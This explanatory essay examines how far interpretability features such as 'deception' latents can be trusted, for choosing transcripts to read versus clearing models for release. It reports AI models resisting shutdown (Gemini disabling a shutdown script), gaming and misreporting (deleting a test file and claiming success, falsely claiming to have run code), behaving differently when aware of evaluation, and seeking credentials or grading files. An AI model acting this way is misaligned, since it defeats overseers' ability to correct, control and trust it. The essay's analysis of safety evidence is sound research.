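Even after good tests, a researcher usually can't be certain that a latent's label is correct, and still has to decide how to use the latent. *Believing* that a feature is real means giving it a high probability, while *accepting* it means relying on it for some purpose, such as choosing which of a chatbot's conversations to read. People can believe in a feature without accepting it for a given purpose, or accept it without believing in it. A safety team may sensibly read the conversations in which a doubtful "deception" latent is active. The same team may decide that the inactivity of a latent they are 90% sure about is not enough reason to release a model.

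### Inductive risk

In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make a value judgement whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide how much is enough, and that should depend on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

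Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses. They can report a probability and let other people decide what to do. A batch of vaccine might be meant for children or for animals, and no single standard of evidence suits both uses. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought that settling on a probability also means accepting a claim on limited evidence.

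Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument in 2000 to choices scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists had to decide whether borderline slides showed tumours. Counting them as tumours could overstate the danger, and not counting them could understate it. The book *Exploring Inductive Risk* also covers critics who think citizens and policymakers, rather than scientists, should make such value judgements.

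For neural network features, Jeffrey's advice seems mostly right, because someone who publishes a latent can't know how others will use it. But Douglas's point applies too, since a reported reappearance rate depends on the similarity threshold, and the number of transcripts counted as "deceptive" depends on the activation threshold. A probability is therefore much more useful if the report also states the choices behind it.

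### Acting on a latent for deception

Suppose there is a probability of 0.6 that a latent labelled "deception" is what its label says, and it activates during a conversation. A needless inquiry would cost 1, and missing a real problem would cost 20. If p is the probability of a real problem, ignoring the activation costs 20p on average and an inquiry costs 1 − p. The inquiry is worthwhile if

20p > 1 − p, or p > 1/21 ≈ 0.048.

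If a correct label means that the latent is active only when there is a problem, then p = 0.6. Ignoring the latent would lead to an average loss of 12, compared with 0.4 for the inquiry.

A genuine deception latent would probably also be active while the model wrote a story about a con man. If only one in five of its activations pointed to a real problem, p would be 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, still well above the threshold. The inquiry stops being worthwhile when fewer than about one in 13 activations point to a real problem.

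Now suppose the latent stays inactive throughout testing, and the developer wants to use this to clear the model for release. A wrong clearance costs 20 and a needless delay costs 1. If q is the probability that the model is safe, clearing it is worthwhile only if

q > 20(1 − q), or q > 20/21 ≈ 0.952.

If the clearance is right only when the label is right, q is 0.6, which is far too low to justify clearing the model. The expected loss would be 8 from clearing it, compared with 0.6 from a delay. Passing one more good test could change this. If that multiplied the odds by 16, they would rise from 1.5 to 24, a probability of 0.96.

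A correct label is still not enough to make silence reassuring. Suppose that one model in ten is deceptive, and that the label is certainly right but the latent misses half of the deceptive models, perhaps because it is active on false promises and not on bluffs. The probability that a model is deceptive even though the latent stayed inactive is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.053,

which is above the limit of 1/21, so the developer should not clear the model on this evidence. Many latents are narrower than their labels, as the apostrophe latent was, and a high detection score doesn't rule this out.

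The harm values here are invented, and wrongly clearing a very capable model might be thousands of times worse than a delay. That would make an inquiry even easier to justify and a clearance much harder.

### Three published rules

Mechanistic Validity is an online framework for judging claims about what the parts of a network do. Its *Verdicts* lists five grades, which resemble the graded ratings of evidence in medicine. To reach a grade, a claim has to meet all the requirements for that grade and for the grades below it.

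| Verdict | Main additional requirements | Example given |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A defined claim, a prediction that could fail, a measurement | SAE latents without causal tests |
| Causally suggestive | Ablation does more damage than ablating random parts of the same size | Most published circuits |
| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism alone can produce the behaviour, and ablating it does much less damage to other behaviours | A circuit for "greater than" |
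| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the result holds on new text or in models of other sizes | Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences |
| Validated (within scope) | The function of every part is known, a new numerical prediction has come true, and the limits of the claim have been tested | Modular addition |

Two other verdicts are separate from this scale: "underdetermined", when several explanations fit the evidence equally well, and "disconfirmed". The weakest kind of evidence determines the grade, so a strong ablation result can't make up for an unreliable measurement.

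A typical latent from a single SAE would stay at "proposed", however high its detection score. The framework's example is a latent for nouns in GPT-2. It is mostly active on nouns, and its direction is close to a noun probe's, but nobody has intervened on it. Agreement between an SAE and a probe is therefore not enough for the second grade.

The citation latent could reach that grade if removing it clearly damaged Pythia's predictions. The third grade requires results to replicate across at least two of prompts, ablation methods and random seeds. A latent that never reappeared with another seed could still pass if its results replicated across prompts and ablation methods. It would be more likely to fail at "triangulated", which requires different methods to find mostly the same parts. For induction heads in GPT-2, Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 4* gives an overlap of 0.72, meaning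 that 72% of the parts found by either of two methods were found by both. A claim loses this grade if the methods share a hidden assumption.

Even the top grade is provisional. The framework gives it to the trigonometric account of modular addition, which researchers have since disputed. The evidence is stronger for the periodic patterns than for the algorithm, so it would be better to grade the two claims separately.

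*Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Long, 2025) proposes a stricter test for multilingual models. Ablating a proposed mechanism must damage the behaviour, and patching in its activity from a text with a different meaning must change the output as predicted. Both effects must hold in every language tested. Patching between a sentence and its translation, or patching the parts that only identify the language, should change almost nothing.

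A mechanism's score in each language is the share of these interventions that turn out as predicted, and its lowest score must pass the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a mechanism that scores 0.98 in English, 0.97 in French and 0.75 in German fails, although its average is 0.9. Long sets the threshold by running the test on placebos, such as random circuits, so that only a small, chosen share of them pass.

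This rule would reject a "deception" latent that worked only in English, which is reasonable if the label just says "deception". But it would be hard to apply to the latent for the apostrophe in "let's", which has no counterpart in many languages. Features like that need to be tested with a different kind of variation, such as a change of style. Long's paper describes planned experiments but reports no results, so it doesn't show how many genuine features the rule would reject.

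In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud puts more weight on prediction. In the Predict-Intervene-Validate pipeline, a researcher registers a prediction in advance and tests it on networks that weren't used to form it. The researcher then intervenes, with controls and several sizes of intervention, and finally tests the claim under new conditions without adjusting any settings.

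Bugaud tried this procedure on a claim about small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. On 300 new networks, the test picked out 92.0% of the networks that had the predicted property, and 97.8% of the networks it picked out had that property. All 393 interventions had the expected effect. The procedure also rejected 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses, which shows that it is strict but not that all 13 were false.

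The pipeline is for claims about a population of networks, so it can't directly assess one latent in one model. Researchers could adapt it by treating repeated SAE runs as the population. Before training a new SAE, they would predict that it will contain a latent separating Supreme Court citations from sentences about U.S. exports. Unlike a search for the same direction, this test would allow for dictionaries that divide the information differently.

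### Whether usefulness is enough

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind recommends measuring progress by results on tasks that stand in for a real safety goal. The team cares less about whether a feature is a unit the network itself uses.

The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) is Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda points out that this simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

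The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and found it hard to tell what lowering reconstruction error had achieved. They had expected classifiers built from a few SAE latents to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly wrong. They still recommend SAEs for finding things nobody thought to look for, but would rather build a labelled dataset for a known concept.

Researchers sometimes needed no features to investigate a model's behavior. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, they read the model's written reasoning and guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it. After they made clear in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

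The best reply to the pragmatic view is that a feature is useful only under particular conditions, and someone who doesn't know what it represents can't tell when it will stop being useful. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to open admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. Similarly, subtracting a direction could increase misaligned behaviour by making a model less aware that it is being tested, or by making it less cautious in general. Only the first explanation would make the new rate a better estimate of how the model behaves outside tests.

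*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises the related objection that this approach selects work for beating simple baselines, whether or not the work produced any understanding.

Usefulness seems to be enough reason to accept a feature when someone checks each result, for example by reading every conversation that a latent picks out. It isn't enough to rule out a problem in a model, because a latent that has stopped working looks the same as one with nothing to detect.

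### Whether such findings last

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) is much more negative. It argues that interpretability findings regularly cause excitement but that "none have stood the test of time". Its examples include saliency maps and the BERT neuron with several meanings. In another example, researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. SAEs also did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

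The article also argues more generally that an explanation a person can understand has to leave out most unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is because the weights of a modern model take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up about a paragraph.

The curve detectors, the Othello board representation and the periodic patterns in modular addition have all survived further study, so "none" is too strong an answer to how much to trust a feature. The AI Frontiers article's examples were selected because they failed, so they can't show how often findings fail. In several of them, a test on a randomised network or a second collection of text exposed the error, so such tests are worth running before believing a feature. The article favours methods that read and change patterns spread across many neurons, but those methods also produce labelled directions, and the labels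 can be wrong in the same ways.

The argument about unusual cases is harder to answer. Nanda, who leads research in this field, accepts something close to it. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, Nanda doesn't see a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. The argument is a serious objection to judging a model safe because no worrying feature was active, but a much weaker one to using a latent to choose which transcripts to read, since a latent that misses half of the dangerous cases still finds the other half.

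### Features in Anthropic's assessments of its models

Anthropic publishes a *system card*, a report on its tests, with each major Claude model. For the April 2026 card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an SAE trained on one layer, directions for emotions and personality traits, and steering. It also used an *activation verbalizer*, a version of the model trained to describe single activations in words. Anthropic warned that these descriptions can contain made-up details, but it regarded a concept as well supported if the concept appeared in them consistently, especially across several tokens.

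Anthropic often used latents to decide what to read. It chose latents for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, then flagged training transcripts in which one of these latents reached the top 1% compared with a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. Anthropic discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, and people reviewed the most worrying of the rest. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" latent was active while the model searched for files about how its task would be scored. Anyone can see the search in the transcript, so a wrong label would have wasted only some reading time.

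Other findings depended more on the methods themselves. In 7.6% of its turns in simulated tests of its behaviour, the model showed signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, usually without saying so. As a control, Anthropic looked for the same signs in ordinary coding sessions and found them in seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. But ordinary coding is less dramatic than the tests, and Anthropic notes that false alarms could be more common when more is at stake.

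A probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. Anthropic said it had more confidence in transcripts that both methods clearly flagged, and gave four examples. Each example had to be in the top 5% of the probe's scores. About one in 20 of the verbalizer's findings would meet that standard even if the two methods were unrelated, so four examples add little evidence. Comparing the total number of agreements with the number expected by chance would be more informative.

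The steering tests had better controls. Anthropic subtracted directions related to evaluation awareness and, for comparison, random directions, such as one based on sentences about trains arriving and leaving. Subtracting the evaluation directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. The random directions had smaller or no clear effects, which makes it less likely that any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect.

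Steering also showed that one latent's label was a poor guide to its effect. The latent, labeled "unsafe and risky code", was active while the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Strengthening it made the model refuse to continue instead of searching more. Weakening it also reduced the search, because the model then did the task by ordinary means. Anthropic thinks the latent represents both the action and the idea that the action is bad.

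In another case, the SAE and the verbalizer gave conflicting results. The model had deleted a test file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's output referred to grading on about 10% of the tokens, but Anthropic found no SAE latent for awareness of a grader. Anthropic was "inclined to trust this signal" from the verbalizer and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned such a latent. That may be correct, and Anthropic could check it by looking for latents that respond to text openly about graders. But the model's instructions mentioned a reward for passing tests, so the verbalizer's output might simply have reflected the subject of the conversation. Anthropic says it did not test whether the supposed awareness affected the model's behaviour.

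Anthropic's wording varied in strength. In the April card, it wrote that latents indicated "some degree of awareness" that actions were unsafe or against the rules, but that in the case of the login credentials, neither method clearly showed the model knew its actions were wrong. In the summary of its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that its analyses of the model "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". The evidence for the later model may have been stronger, but someone who read only the summary could easily miss how much this claim depends on the labels of latents or on a verbalizer's descriptions.

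The section on the model's internals in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) relied on a single method. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes the method's idea as training Claude to explain its own activations. A Claude-based investigator compared these explanations with what the model had written, Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. All the activations came from an early version of the model.

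In one example, the model had rewritten the computer opponent for a browser game and claimed that the new version won decisively "in my runs", although it had no way to run code. According to the explanations of its activations, it had never run the experiment. The transcript alone proves that the claim was false, but the conclusion that the model *knew* it was false depends on the explanations. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that such methods can invent the thoughts they are meant to monitor. Versions of Claude produced, compared and grouped the explanations, so they might all have made the same mistake.

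Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns it found indicated "significant misalignment concerns". This conclusion is closer to clearing a model than to choosing what to read, so it needs stronger evidence. Anthropic also relied on thousands of simulated investigations and on monitoring of the model's use inside the company, both covered in the same card. But one method applied to an early version of the model could add only a little to the evidence for clearing it.

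### What a provisional report should state

*Provisional acceptance* means relying on a feature for a stated purpose while naming the evidence that would end this reliance. Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and a few lines are enough to show how far a claim meets these standards. For the citation latent, they might look like this:

| Item | Citation latent in Pythia-160M |
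|---|---|
| Method and settings | One TopK SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on the output of the sixth MLP with eight billion tokens. Detection score 0.865 on 200 snippets; chosen as an example partly for its high score |
| Null result | Not tested for this latent. Other SAEs on randomised copies of Pythia-160M got explanation scores similar to those on the trained model |
| Reappearance rate | No match in the one other run reported for it (similarity 0.10 to its assigned partner) |
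| Other methods tried | No probe and no intervention |
| Permitted use | Finding passages for a person to read. Not evidence that Pythia relies on the latent, or that a text contains no citations |
| Grounds for withdrawal | It is as active on "U.S. exports" as on citations, or SAEs on randomised copies often contain a latent that separates the two equally well |

The report should also name the exact version of the model. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the effects of individual latents often changed during the later stages of training. Researchers who accepted a latent in an early version therefore need to test it again in the released one.

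Before running the tests, researchers should write down which results would make them withdraw their acceptance of a feature. Otherwise, they may be tempted to explain away a bad result, for example by deciding afterwards that the second SAE was too small.
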